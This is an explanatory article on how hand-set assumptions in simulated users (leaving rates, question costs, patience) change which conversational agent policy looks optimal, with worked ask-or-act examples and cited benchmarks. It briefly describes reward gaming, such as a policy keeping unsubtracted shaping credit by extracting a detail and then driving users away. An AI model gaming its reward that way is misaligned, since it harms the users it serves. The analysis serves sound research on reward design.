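# Reward misspecification from simulated users: how calibrating a reward on real behaviour can change which policy is optimal

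## How simulated users and assumed rewards decide which agent looks best

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person while researchers train or evaluate an AI agent. The agent may book cinema tickets, repair software or search a help forum. It follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. A reward is a number that scores an outcome or a step. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, which is the average total across all the ways the conversation might go, weighted by their probability.

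Some of the numbers in such a set-up are assumptions about people, such as how much a question annoys them or how many questions they will answer before giving up. Researchers often set these numbers by hand. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward researchers use to choose a policy and the value of that policy's outcomes to real people. The obvious remedy is calibration, which means setting the numbers so that the model reproduces measured human behaviour or outcomes. Calibration changes the ranking of policies in some cases but not in others.

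Researchers simulate users mostly because working with real people is expensive. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring reward, which can take a very large number of conversations. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) called learning from scratch with real users impractical in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute because they contain only users' replies to the original agent, not how users would have replied to a different one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) similarly say that recruiting people for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat.

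Skill learned from simulated users can carry over to people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to train a small language model to ask about vague requests for images. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the training brought users closer to a reference image with fewer questions. But the choice of simulated user matters. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a purpose-built simulated user and reports that, across eight environments, agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. This held under all nine unseen user models in the evaluation. Those nine were also simulated, so the result is good evidence that the choice of training user affects the agent, but weaker evidence about which agent people would prefer.

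### Rules, fitted models and prompted models

*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) classifies simulated users by technique, as agenda-based, neural or language-model-based. For finding assumed values, it is more useful to classify them by the source of their behaviour, which may be hand-written rules, a model fitted to records of people, or a prompted language model.

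The ticket-booking user of Li and colleagues runs on rules. At the start of a conversation the program draws a goal from a file, such as a film, a theatre, a date and a number of seats. It keeps an agenda, a stack of things it still has to tell or ask the agent, and takes items off the top as the conversation proceeds. When the agent announces that it is ready to book, the program checks the booking against the goal. A cap on the number of turns does the work of impatience. (The category is a little untidy. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects that people wrongly file agenda-based users under rules, because the agenda is a probabilistic framework.)

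A fitted model takes its behaviour from data. Early versions predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone. If three in ten recorded users hung up when the system asked them to repeat themselves, three in ten simulated users would too. Such a user has no goal and almost no memory, so it can contradict itself. More recently, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on about 130,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The simulated user writes the next message and rates the assistant from 1 to 5, and that rating can serve as the reward for training an assistant. People wrote the user messages in the training data, but another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred the ratings from the conversations, so the reward still depends on a model's guess about what those people thought.

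A prompted user is an ordinary language model instructed to act as a user. In the τ-bench family of benchmarks, where an agent handles customer-service requests, the model receives a private description of a customer and instructions, such as to withhold details until the agent asks for them. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found that these users often break that instruction; one opened a conversation by giving its name and phone number. Jain and Sandhu also tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, with seven different models as the customer over 375 tasks. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 0.796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that the success rate of another fixed agent, GPT-4o, differed by nearly nine points between two versions of Claude Sonnet as the user.

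### An assistant that can ask or act

In this example with invented numbers, an assistant receives an unclear request. It can act at once and be right 80% of the time, or ask a question first and always be right. The reward is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and asking a question subtracts 0.05.

If nobody leaves, asking scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and acting scores 0.80, so the assistant should ask.

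Now suppose that 18% of people leave when the assistant asks them a question. Their tasks go undone and score 0, and the 0.05 penalty for asking still applies. Asking then scores 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77. Acting still scores 0.80, so it is now the better policy, even though the assistant is as capable as before.

The arithmetic behind this is the definition of expected reward for an action *a*, where *r* runs over the things the user might do in response:

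expected reward of *a* = sum over *r* of P(*r* given *a*) × R(*a*, *r*)

If the agent asks, the user answers with probability 0.82, for a reward of 0.95, or leaves with probability 0.18, for a reward of −0.05, so the sum is 0.779 − 0.009 = 0.77. The user model supplies P and the reward function supplies R. Because they are multiplied together, an error in either changes the total. If every user stays but the penalty for a question is 0.25 instead of 0.05, asking drops to 0.75 and loses again.

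So whether an agent should ask or act depends on how much a question burdens users and how many of them leave.

### What a question costs

Researchers mostly choose the reward values themselves. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents for programming and research tasks with a reward that included the user's effort. Questions that the simulated user could answer easily carried no penalty, and a session with only easy questions earned a bonus of 0.05. The penalty was 0.1 for a question that the user thought about but could not answer, and 0.5 for one that would have required the user to read code or documentation. The agent asked 4.65 questions on average in preliminary runs without these terms, 0.81 with the penalties alone, and 1.10 with both the penalties and the bonus.

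Sun and colleagues picked the coefficients to balance the agent's questioning and to stop it from collecting reward in unintended ways. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't measure how much a question burdens a programmer. When 33 people with programming experience tried the agents, they judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases, a decent result for hand-picked coefficients. But the trained agent asked them more high-effort questions than the comparison agents did, and Sun and colleagues attribute part of the added burden to a gap between simulated and real effort.

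*When and What to Ask* (2026) instead gives good questions a positive reward, with 1.0 for a question that covers every missing point. It subtracts 0.8 for a question that misses them all and 2.0 for answering too early. Every task in the benchmark is designed to have something missing, so a heavy penalty for answering early makes sense there. It would make less sense for an assistant whose users are mostly clear and in a hurry.

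Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, modelled how many rounds of questions a search system should ask. Their model assigns a cost to each query, each round of answering the system's questions and each result inspected, and assumes the searcher wants to reach a given gain at the lowest total cost. The best number of rounds falls as the cost of answering increases and rises as the cost of writing a new query increases. They add that researchers must measure the actual costs before the model can predict anything about a particular system.

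The reward covers the finished task as well as questions, and the score for the task may also miss what people care about. τ-bench checks whether the database ends in exactly the right state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that this measure was largely unrelated to the quality human users perceived.

### What the user does when asked

Assumptions about behaviour are easier to overlook because they may concern something the simulated user cannot do. In *CIRCLE*, Erbacher and Soulier (2023) tested a system that offers search suggestions over several turns. Their simulated user picks the best suggestion most of the time and a random one with a set probability. They deliberately gave it no stopping rule so that they could record performance at every turn. But because this user never leaves, every system is tested under the conditions in the first half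 of the ask-or-act example, where asking carries no risk of losing the user.

Other simulated users have limited patience or can decline help. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), the user has a patience budget, and the agent can approach the user only while enough of it remains. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that propose help unasked, and its simulated user can reject a proposal. The simulated user's prompt includes an instruction to be strict about accepting, so the acceptance rate depends partly on that instruction.

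Whether asking is better than acting also depends on what users do when their patience runs out. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the best expected outcome after hearing the answer minus the best expected outcome without it. In the ask-or-act example, that is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20, four times the penalty for asking. Their simulated users may decline to answer, in which case the assistant goes ahead with what it already knows. If 18% of people in the example decline in this way instead of leaving, asking scores 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.914. That is higher than the 0.80 for acting immediately, whereas acting was the better choice when the same 18% left.

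*Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (Wang and Ai, 2022) describes an experiment close to the example, in which simulated users can leave the conversation. It uses support conversations from a Microsoft forum and gives the simulated user two hand-set numbers: patience, the total number of questions it will answer, and tolerance, the number of irrelevant questions it will accept. If the user leaves, the conversation counts as a failure. With unlimited patience, two simple policies compare as follows.

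| Irrelevant questions forgiven | Answer at once: correct | Ask once, then answer: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 37.9% |
| 1 | 39.9% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 46.0% |

Asking a question first does worse than answering immediately if users leave at the first irrelevant question, but better if they forgive one, because the system often fails to find a relevant question to ask. The choice of measure can also change which rule does better. When users tolerate at most two questions and forgive two irrelevant ones, asking one question gives more correct answers (48.4% against 46.6%), but answering immediately scores higher on a measure that gives partial credit when the right answer is lower in the list (0.591 against 0.577). These reversals are between two fairly crude rules. In both settings, Wang and Ai also trained a policy that decides case by case whether to ask, and it beat both rules.

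### Wrong scores and wrong winners

A wrong assumption about users nearly always makes a policy's predicted score wrong, but it may not change which policy ranks first. Even if it does, the chosen policy may score only slightly below the best one. Suppose a designer assumes that nobody leaves and therefore deploys the asking policy, with a predicted score of 0.95. The table shows the results for different true leaving rates, again using the invented numbers.

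| True share who leave | Asking | Acting | Loss from having chosen to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | none |
| 16% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 18% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

At a true leaving rate of 5%, the predicted score is off by 0.05, but the designer still picks the right policy. At 16%, the prediction is off by 0.16 and the designer picks the wrong policy, but this loses only 0.01 completed tasks per request. At 40%, the wrong policy loses 0.25 completed tasks per request. The size of the error in the score is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on whether the true leaving rate is above the switching value, the rate at which the two policies score equally, and by how much.

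*One Battle After Another* (2025), a benchmark of how long language models keep following instructions in conversation, raised the simulated user's patience from 1 to 3. Dialogues became roughly twice as long, and GPT-5's lead over Llama-4-Maverick grew from 5.01 turns to 11.90. A wrong patience value would badly misstate that lead, but GPT-5 ranks ahead at either setting. The 15-point swing that Jain and Sandhu measured is harder to interpret because they tested only one agent, GPT-5.5. A simulated customer that makes the task easier for GPT-5.5 may help other agents equally, leaving the ranking unchanged, or it may suit some agents' habits better than others', which could change the ranking. Finding out which happens requires testing several agents with several simulated users.

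## Finding the assumed values that decide the ranking

Testing every agent with every simulated user would be slow, and many of the numbers in a typical set-up could be quite wrong without changing which agent wins. The first step is to list every hand-chosen value, and the second is to work out which of them could change the winner.

The list of assumed values is usually longer than it looks, because some of them are stated in words. In the ask-or-act example, two values are given as numbers. Asking a question lowers the reward by 0.05, and acting at once is right 80% of the time. Two more are given in words. "Nobody leaves" sets the leaving rate to zero, and "always right after asking" sets the reliability of people's answers to 100%.

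*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RegretBench, a benchmark with more of these assumed values. It tests how well language models clear up ambiguous requests. A conversation scores 1 if the model settles on the right interpretation and 0 if it doesn't, with deductions for every token (a short piece of text) the model writes and penalties for events such as a question that doesn't address the ambiguity. The list for RegretBench would include the deduction per token, the size of each penalty, the equal probability of each interpretation and the limit of five questions.

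The assumed values would also include the simulated user's personality, which isn't a single number. The main comparison uses a cooperative user, with whom Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick practically tie, at 0.566 and 0.565. With a vague user, Llama 4 Maverick leads 0.529 to 0.433.

### The switching value in the ask-or-act example

Let *L* be the share of people who leave when the assistant asks, *c* the cost of a question and *g* the chance that a guess is wrong. Asking scores 1 − *L* − *c*, and acting scores 1 − *g*. The assistant should therefore ask only if

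*L* + *c* < *g*

With a question cost of 0.05 and a 20% chance of a wrong guess, asking has a higher expected reward than guessing as long as fewer than 15% of people leave. That 15% is the switching value of the leaving rate. If nobody leaves, the switching value of the question cost is 0.20.

A designer who thinks the share of people who leave could be anywhere between 5% and 30% has to measure it. Measurement is unnecessary if the designer is confident that the share is about 2%, since no realistic correction will raise it to 15%.

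Hidden values, such as the reliability of answers, belong on the list because they can change the switching values of other assumptions. If the assistant is right only 90% of the time after hearing an answer, asking scores 0.9 × (1 − *L*) − 0.05, and the switching value of the leaving rate falls from 15% to about 5.6%.

### Regions in which each policy wins

The same reasoning works with more policies and more numbers, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is anything that can be counted in a conversation, such as completed tasks, questions or minutes of waiting. The value of a policy π is then

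value of π = *w*₁ × μ₁(π) + *w*₂ × μ₂(π) + …

where each *w* is a weight and each μ(π) is the expected total of that feature when the agent follows π. In the ask-or-act example with nobody leaving, asking has expected totals of 1 completed task and 1 question, and acting has 0.8 and 0. The weights are 1 and −0.05.

Policy A beats policy B when

*w*₁ × (μ₁(A) − μ₁(B)) + *w*₂ × (μ₂(A) − μ₂(B)) + … > 0

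The weights that make this sum zero form a flat surface, which is a line if there are two weights and a plane if there are three. A scores higher on one side of the surface and B on the other. With many policies, each one is optimal in the region where it beats or ties with every rival, and these regions have flat boundaries. Calibration that moves the weights within a region changes the scores, but the optimal policy changes only if the weights cross a boundary.

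The two best models on RegretBench have almost the same reward, 0.6586 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.6584 for GPT 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro finds the right interpretation 83.9% of the time, but loses 0.140 to the token charge and 0.041 to penalties. GPT 4.1 is right 79.3% of the time and loses only 0.113 and 0.021. The switching value of the token charge is therefore almost exactly the charge that Ta and colleagues assumed. Lowering the charge would widen Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, while raising it slightly would put GPT 4.1 ahead, and doubling it would put GPT 4.1 ahead by 0.545 to 0.519. Ta and colleagues apply one fixed cost profile to all models, though they acknowledge that some applications need a different trade-off.

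By contrast, GPT 5 Mini ranks below GPT 4.1 at any token charge, because it is right less often, uses more tokens and incurs more penalties.

When only one weight varies, each policy's value is a linear function of that weight, so each policy is best over at most one range of weights. As the penalty per question rises, the average number of questions the best policy asks can only fall or stay the same. If a sweep shows that number increasing with the penalty, the cause is noise or a training problem.

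An assumption about behaviour, such as the rate at which people leave, changes the expected totals rather than the weights, so it moves the boundary where two policies tie. If 18% of people leave when asked a question, asking completes 0.82 tasks on average instead of 1, and the penalty per question at which asking and acting tie drops from 0.20 to 0.02. The effect compounds in longer conversations. If 10% of people leave at each question, 27% have left after three. The boundaries may not be flat for values like these, so the designer has to recompute the scores at several settings.

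### Changes that leave the winner alone

Some entries on the list need no measurement because they can't affect the choice of policy. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every conversation, doesn't change the ranking. Adding a positive constant to every *turn* can change it, because that favours policies that have longer conversations.

A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping, a way of giving an agent credit for progress during training. Suppose a designer wants to reward the assistant as soon as it learns a missing detail. The designer gives every state of the conversation a number Φ, called its potential: 0 at the start, 0.1 once the assistant knows the detail and 0 when the conversation is over. Each step then earns an extra

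Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole conversation the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). That is the same for every policy, here zero. The assistant collects 0.1 when it learns the detail and pays it back at the end. (If the designer discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the extra term becomes γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), and the conclusion is the same.)

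The cancellation happens in every conversation, so it doesn't depend on how users behave. But the program must subtract the credit however the conversation ends. If it doesn't do this when a user quits, a policy that extracts the detail and then drives users away keeps 0.1 each time.

The bonus of 0.05 that Sun and colleagues gave to sessions with only easy questions can change how policies rank, because only some sessions earn it and nothing later subtracts it. Their agent asked more questions with the bonus than without it, so the bonus belongs on the list of values to check.

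### When the lead is large enough

Errors in the predicted scores can leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose policy A's predicted score is wrong by at most *e*(A), and policy B's by at most *e*(B). If A's predicted lead is larger than *e*(A) + *e*(B), A is better even if its true score is as low as the error allows and B's is as high.

If A's predicted lead over B is smaller than *e*(A) + *e*(B), the sum of the errors in their scores, choosing A may be a mistake, but the loss is at most that sum minus the lead. In the ask-or-act example, asking has a predicted lead of 0.15 when the designer assumes that nobody leaves. The score for acting is correct, so only the error for asking counts, and the ranking is safe as long as that error stays below 0.15. If 40% of people actually leave, the error is 0.40 and the designer loses 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, the maximum possible for that error.

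This test is often too cautious because it allows for the two errors to have opposite signs, while competing policies usually share much of their error. For example, if both policies ask exactly one question, an error in the penalty for each question shifts both scores by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Where possible, it is better to work out the error in the *difference* between the scores.

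### A breakeven price for attention

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent attempt to quantify the downside of asking questions. They tested eight language models on four kinds of customer-service task with simulated users. The agents could ask unlimited optional questions in one condition and were limited to one, two or three in the others.

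Each optional question has an attention cost:

cost of a question = 1 + κ₁ × (1 − readability / 20) + κ₂ × (1 − value / 10)

A language model acting as judge scores readability from 0 to 20 and the value of asking from 0 to 10. A question has low value if, for instance, the user has already answered it. The two surcharge weights, κ₁ and κ₂, are both 1, so a question costs between 1 and 3 units. One with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Adding up the questions gives the cost of the session, and the overall score is

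utility = task reward − price × attention cost

The price is the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Zhang and colleagues fixed the surcharge weights before collecting any human judgments, but they chose the price of 0.03 after the evaluation, as an illustration. They say the true price is unknown and differs between users.

They therefore also report the breakeven price, at which asking freely and asking under a budget have equal utility. It is the reward lost divided by the attention cost saved. With a budget of three questions, the average reward falls from 0.494 to 0.466 and the average cost from 4.42 to 2.84 units:

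breakeven price = (0.494 − 0.466) / (4.42 − 2.84) = 0.028 / 1.58 ≈ 0.018

The budget makes users better off if they value avoiding a unit of cost at more than 0.018, and worse off otherwise. The illustrative value of 0.03 favours the budget, but a value of 0.01 would not.

The paper's main results show attention cost on a display scale where 15 raw units count as 100. Dividing by the saving on that scale, instead of the raw saving, would give a breakeven of about 0.003, so a price of 0.01 would seem to favour the budget when it actually favours free asking.

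The average also hides large differences between agents. The same calculation for individual models gives the following.

| Agent | Reward: free, budget of 3 | Raw cost: free, budget of 3 | Breakeven price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 0.494, 0.466 | 4.42, 2.84 | 0.018 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.744, 0.743 | 2.95, 2.56 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489, 0.448 | 6.72, 3.59 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.534, 0.495 | 4.29, 3.10 | 0.033 |
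| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.291, 0.266 | 1.82, 1.49 | 0.08 |

GPT-6-Astra does almost as well with a limit on questions as without one, so even a tiny penalty per question justifies the limit. For GPT-5.4, unlimited asking still narrowly beats a limit of three questions at the illustrative penalty. The penalty at which the ranking switches is specific to each pair of policies, so one agent's breakeven value can't be applied to another.

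The best policy also depends on which policies are compared. Among the three budgets and free asking, a budget of one does best on average at a penalty of 0.1 per unit of cost. Zhang and colleagues also ran agents that asked no optional questions. Compared with those agents, a budget of one gains about 0.058 of reward per unit of cost, so not asking is better on average at any penalty above that, including 0.1.

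The surcharge weights can change which policy ranks higher. Setting both to zero, so that every question costs 1, only lowers the saving from a budget of three from 36% to 33% of the cost. But the budget then saves just 0.94 units, which raises the breakeven price from 0.018 to about 0.030. At a price of 0.02, the budget is therefore the better policy only if the surcharges are included.

An assumption can also change the percentage saving a lot while barely moving the breakeven price, so percentage savings are a poor way to find out which assumptions matter. For example, the attention cost leaves out questions that company policy requires, such as identity checks. Counting each of those as one unit cuts the budget's saving from 36% to 17%. The breakeven price moves only to about 0.021, because agents ask only slightly more required questions with the budget than without it (3.66 against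 3.44 per session).

### What people's judgments can confirm

Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of transcripts. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of optional questions but differed in attention cost by at least 0.5 units. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time (95% interval 64.5% to 84.9%). Nearly all of this agreement came from the judged value of the questions, which alone matched the annotators' choices 73.6% of the time. Readability alone matched them 57.3% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance, but the pairs differed little in readability, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

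This is decent evidence that pointless questions tire people in a way that a simple count misses, but it barely constrains the size of the weights. The two conversations in each of those 60 pairs have the same number of questions, so the counts cancel, and multiplying both surcharge weights by ten would leave every pair in the same order.

Comparing which of two conversations is more burdensome cannot reveal the exchange rate between attention and task success, because multiplying every attention burden by the same positive number leaves every comparison unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also hid explicit task outcomes from the annotators and never asked them how much success they would trade for fewer questions. The annotators read the conversations without taking part in them. The study validates the ordering of conversations by burden, but the choice between free asking and a budget depends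 on the exchange rate, which nobody has measured.

The simulated users' instructions can matter as much as the penalty for asking a question. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-6-Astra ask one optional question and compared this plain budget with a version that first checks each proposed question against a memory of the user's answers. The memory check raised reward by 11.7 points out of 100 when users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmark's original instructions. With only 60 tasks, run twice each, the 2.5-point drop could well be noise, but the large advantage clearly didn't carry over to the original instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that neither kind of user is known to be more realistic.

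### Separate costs and question-cost sweeps

A single attention price lumps together things that a designer may want to measure separately. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one busy person. Each agent is missing a piece of information and can search the records for it or ask. The total cost has four parts:

delay weight × periods until the task is done + search cost × searches + submission fee × questions submitted + answer fee × answers given

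The submission fee covers the interruption, and the answer fee covers the time the person spends replying. The difference matters because an agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, in which case the person is interrupted but doesn't have to reply. Since the total is a weighted sum of counts, the fee values at which two policies tie form a flat boundary.

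In one worked example, the reward falls by 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer and 0.1 for each search, and the person is available half of the time. The best policy asks at once if the submission fee is at most 1.5. It waits for one failed search before asking at a fee of 3, three at a fee of 8 and six at a fee of 60. Measuring the fee to one decimal place would be unnecessary in most of that range, though not near 1.5, where the best policy changes.

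In their main benchmark of 864 artificial cases, Wang and colleagues represent the human's burden with two fees, fixed at 0.1 for a submission and 0.5 for an answer. They tested how their proposed policy performs when it relies on wrong probabilities, such as how often the person is available. Its average excess over the lowest possible cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, and the excess reached 10.26% in the worst single case. This is reassuring about errors in the probabilities, but the test did not vary the two fees.

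Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for asking a question in *Ask or Answer*. They trained an agent to correct health misinformation in conversations with simulated users. At each turn, the agent chose whether to ask the user a question or give its correction. The penalty for a question grew with the number already asked. A language model scored the quality of the conversation from 0 to 1.

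| Question cost in training | Average turns | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 |

Varying the penalty per question between 0.01 and 0.05 hardly matters, but setting it to zero makes quality much worse. This is odd, because an agent that isn't penalized for questions can still ask only the useful ones. The best policy at zero penalty therefore can't have lower quality than the best policy at 0.01, so training must have failed to find it.

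A likely explanation is the way Song and colleagues score the two options in training. They score answering now by the quality of that answer, but score asking by the *best* continuation reachable after one more question. Using the best outcome overstates the value of asking, and a small penalty offsets this. If this is right, the 0.01 penalty is partly a correction for the training method and only partly a stand-in for the user's burden. Replacing it with a measured burden could then make the agent worse if that burden turned out to be close to zero. Song and colleagues call their penalty coarse and say that it doesn't capture the mental effort of real users.

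### Reporting a switching value

A switching value is hard to use unless the reader also knows which two policies it separates, what value the designer assumed, what else was held constant and how much a wrong assumption would reduce performance. For the ask-or-act example, a useful report would be: "Asking beats acting if fewer than 15% of people leave, given a penalty of 0.05 per question and a 20% chance of a wrong guess. We assumed that nobody leaves. Each percentage point above 15% loses 0.01 completed tasks per request." If the inputs come from a sample, the switching value also needs an error range, like the 0.012 to 0.024 that Zhang and colleagues give for their breakeven of 0.018.

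The designer should also report whether they solved for a new policy at each setting or only rescored the original two. Rescoring takes little computation, but it can miss a third policy that does better than both. In Wang and Ai's forum experiment, a policy that decided case by case whether to ask did better than both fixed rules.

People usually look for switching values by varying one number at a time, which can miss changes in ranking that occur only when several numbers change together. In the ask-or-act example, asking still scores higher than acting if the leaving rate rises from 0 to 12%, or if the penalty for asking rises from 0.05 to 0.15. If both rise, asking drops to 0.73, below the 0.80 for acting.

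The same thing happens in the expected costs that Wang and colleagues calculated for two rules on four procurement tasks. One rule always asks the person. The other finishes the work that doesn't need the missing information, searches once, and asks only if the search fails.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.5 | 13.40 | 26.33 |
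| Always | 0.1 | 13.40 | 20.73 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 42.65 | 45.85 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 42.65 | 40.25 |

In the top row, always asking leads by 12.93. A lower penalty for searching reduces that lead by 5.60, and a scarcer human reduces it by 9.73. Neither change alters the winner on its own, but together they reduce the lead by 15.33, which reverses the ranking. A researcher who changed only one value at a time would wrongly conclude that the ranking was safe.

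When the reward is a weighted sum, the designer can quickly check all combinations of weights by comparing the current winner with one rival, with each weight set to whichever end of its plausible range is worse for the winner. If the winner still leads, no combination within those ranges can put that rival ahead. If it loses, those weights are a combination that reverses the ranking. Probabilities that act at several turns, such as a chance of leaving after every question, don't generally allow this shortcut, so the designer has to simulate a grid of combinations.

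## Estimating the values from what people do

Once a designer knows which assumed values could change which policy is best, they need to estimate those values. In the ask-or-act example, the two that matter most are the leaving rate and the penalty for asking a question. The designer can estimate the leaving rate from records of conversations, because leaving is observable. The penalty is harder to estimate because no behaviour shows it directly, so the designer has to infer it from ratings, choices or the whole course of a conversation.

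### Some people leave anyway

Suppose the designer finds in real conversations that 18% of people leave after a question, and so switches from asking (0.77) to acting at once (0.80).

That is a mistake if some of those people would have left anyway, because they lost interest, found the answer elsewhere or ran out of time. If 10% of comparable users leave before getting a result even when the assistant doesn't ask, acting scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Asking still scores 0.77, so it is the better policy. Under the original assumption that nobody leaves, both scores were wrong but asking still ranked first. Acting came out ahead only because the calibration corrected the score for asking and not the score for acting.

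Write *L*(ask) and *L*(act) for the two leaving rates, *c* for the cost of a question and *g* for the chance of a wrong guess. The assistant should ask if

*L*(ask) + *c* < 1 − (1 − *L*(act)) × (1 − *g*)

With a background rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.28, and the switching value of *L*(ask) rises from 15% to 23%. So asking is worthwhile as long as it drives away fewer than 13 extra people in 100.

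If we subtract the background rate and set the simulator so that 8% of people leave after a question and nobody leaves otherwise, we get 0.87 for asking and 0.80 for acting. The order is right, but this overstates the lead as 0.07 instead of 0.05 because it ignores that people who leave early also miss out on the assistant's guesses.

### Selection in logged conversations

The 10% has to be estimated from comparable users, and ordinary logs rarely provide them, because whether the agent asked depended on the user. Suppose half of all users are in a hurry. They write vaguer requests, so the old agent asks them more often, and they are also quicker to leave, whatever the agent does.

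| User | Leaves without a question | Leaves after a question | How often the old agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 16% | 24% | 90% |
| Not in a hurry | 4% | 12% | 10% |

A question adds 8 points to the leaving rate in both groups, and the averages over all users are still 10% without a question and 18% with one. But nine in ten of the users the agent asked were in a hurry, compared with one in ten of the others. The logged leaving rates are therefore 22.8% after a question and 5.2% without one. If guesses are equally good for both groups, these rates give asking a score of 0.722 and acting 0.758, so the designer picks the wrong policy, this time after using real data for both.

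*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents working for simulated users with different personalities, has this problem when comparing task success with and without questions. Its agents ask more often on tasks that are harder to begin with, so the benchmark tests the effect of asking by intervention rather than from the raw comparison. Even within the same task, runs with a question did better for four models and worse for five. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The original request succeeded when the agent didn't ask.

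Part of the problem is that the agents asked many poor questions. Of their 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. A leaving rate measured with agents like these is probably too high for an agent that asks better questions.

Randomising the agent's action removes the selection. If a coin decides whether the assistant asks, hurried people are equally common in both groups, apart from chance, and so is every other kind of person, including kinds the designer hasn't thought of. The coin doesn't have to be fair, or the same for everyone. The agent can ask about vague requests with probability 0.9 and clear ones with probability 0.1, provided that it records the probability each time. The designer then weights each conversation by

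1 / (probability of the action that the agent took)

In the example, each unhurried person who received a question counts ten times and each hurried one counts 1.11 times, which brings the leaving rate after a question back to 18%. Weighting cannot help if the agent always asks about vague requests and never about clear ones, because the log then contains no vague request without a question.

The experiment also needs to be big enough to show which policy is better. The policies tie when the effect of a question is 13 points. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of the estimated effect, so an estimate of 8 points doesn't settle the choice. With 1,000 in each group, the interval extends 3 points either side, so all of it lies below 13.

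### Models of when users quit

One leaving rate is enough if the assistant asks at most one question. For longer conversations the designer needs the hazard *h*(*t*), the probability that a user leaves at turn *t* among those who are still there. A common model is

log( *h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*)) ) = α(*t*) + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of leaving. On the right, α(*t*) is a baseline for each turn, and the *x* terms describe the user and the situation, such as whether the assistant has just asked something. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same equation to model the step at which an AI agent stops deferring and makes a claim. In the running example, a question raises the leaving rate from 10% to 18%. This roughly doubles the odds, from 0.11 to 0.22, so *b* is about 0.68.

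The data have one row per user per turn, with a 1 if the user left at that turn and a 0 otherwise. Users who are still talking when the recording stops are "censored", meaning they contribute zeros for the turns they took and no rows after that. For example, if 10 of 100 users leave at the first turn, the recording stops after that turn for another 40, and 9 of the remaining 50 leave at the second turn, the hazard at the second turn is 9/50 = 18%. Treating the 40 as people who left would give a first-turn hazard of 50% instead of 10%.

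The typical failure is to confuse the end of a record with a decision to leave. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) modelled the time until students disengaged, using chat histories that they had donated. Every history ends when the student donates it, so a student who kept using ChatGPT afterwards counts as disengaged. The paper says this openly and treats its results as a description of the donated records. (It also fitted 23 explanatory variables to 36 observations, which is far too many for the individual coefficients to mean much.)

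The definition of leaving can matter more than anything else in the model. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI system for buying advice. In 49 of them, the user never returned to the subject. Nobody said they had bought something or given up, and a silent user may well have got what they wanted. The leaving rate is 73% if silence counts as leaving, but zero if only an explicit statement counts. The switching value in the ask-or-act example lies between these two rates, so this data couldn't settle the choice.

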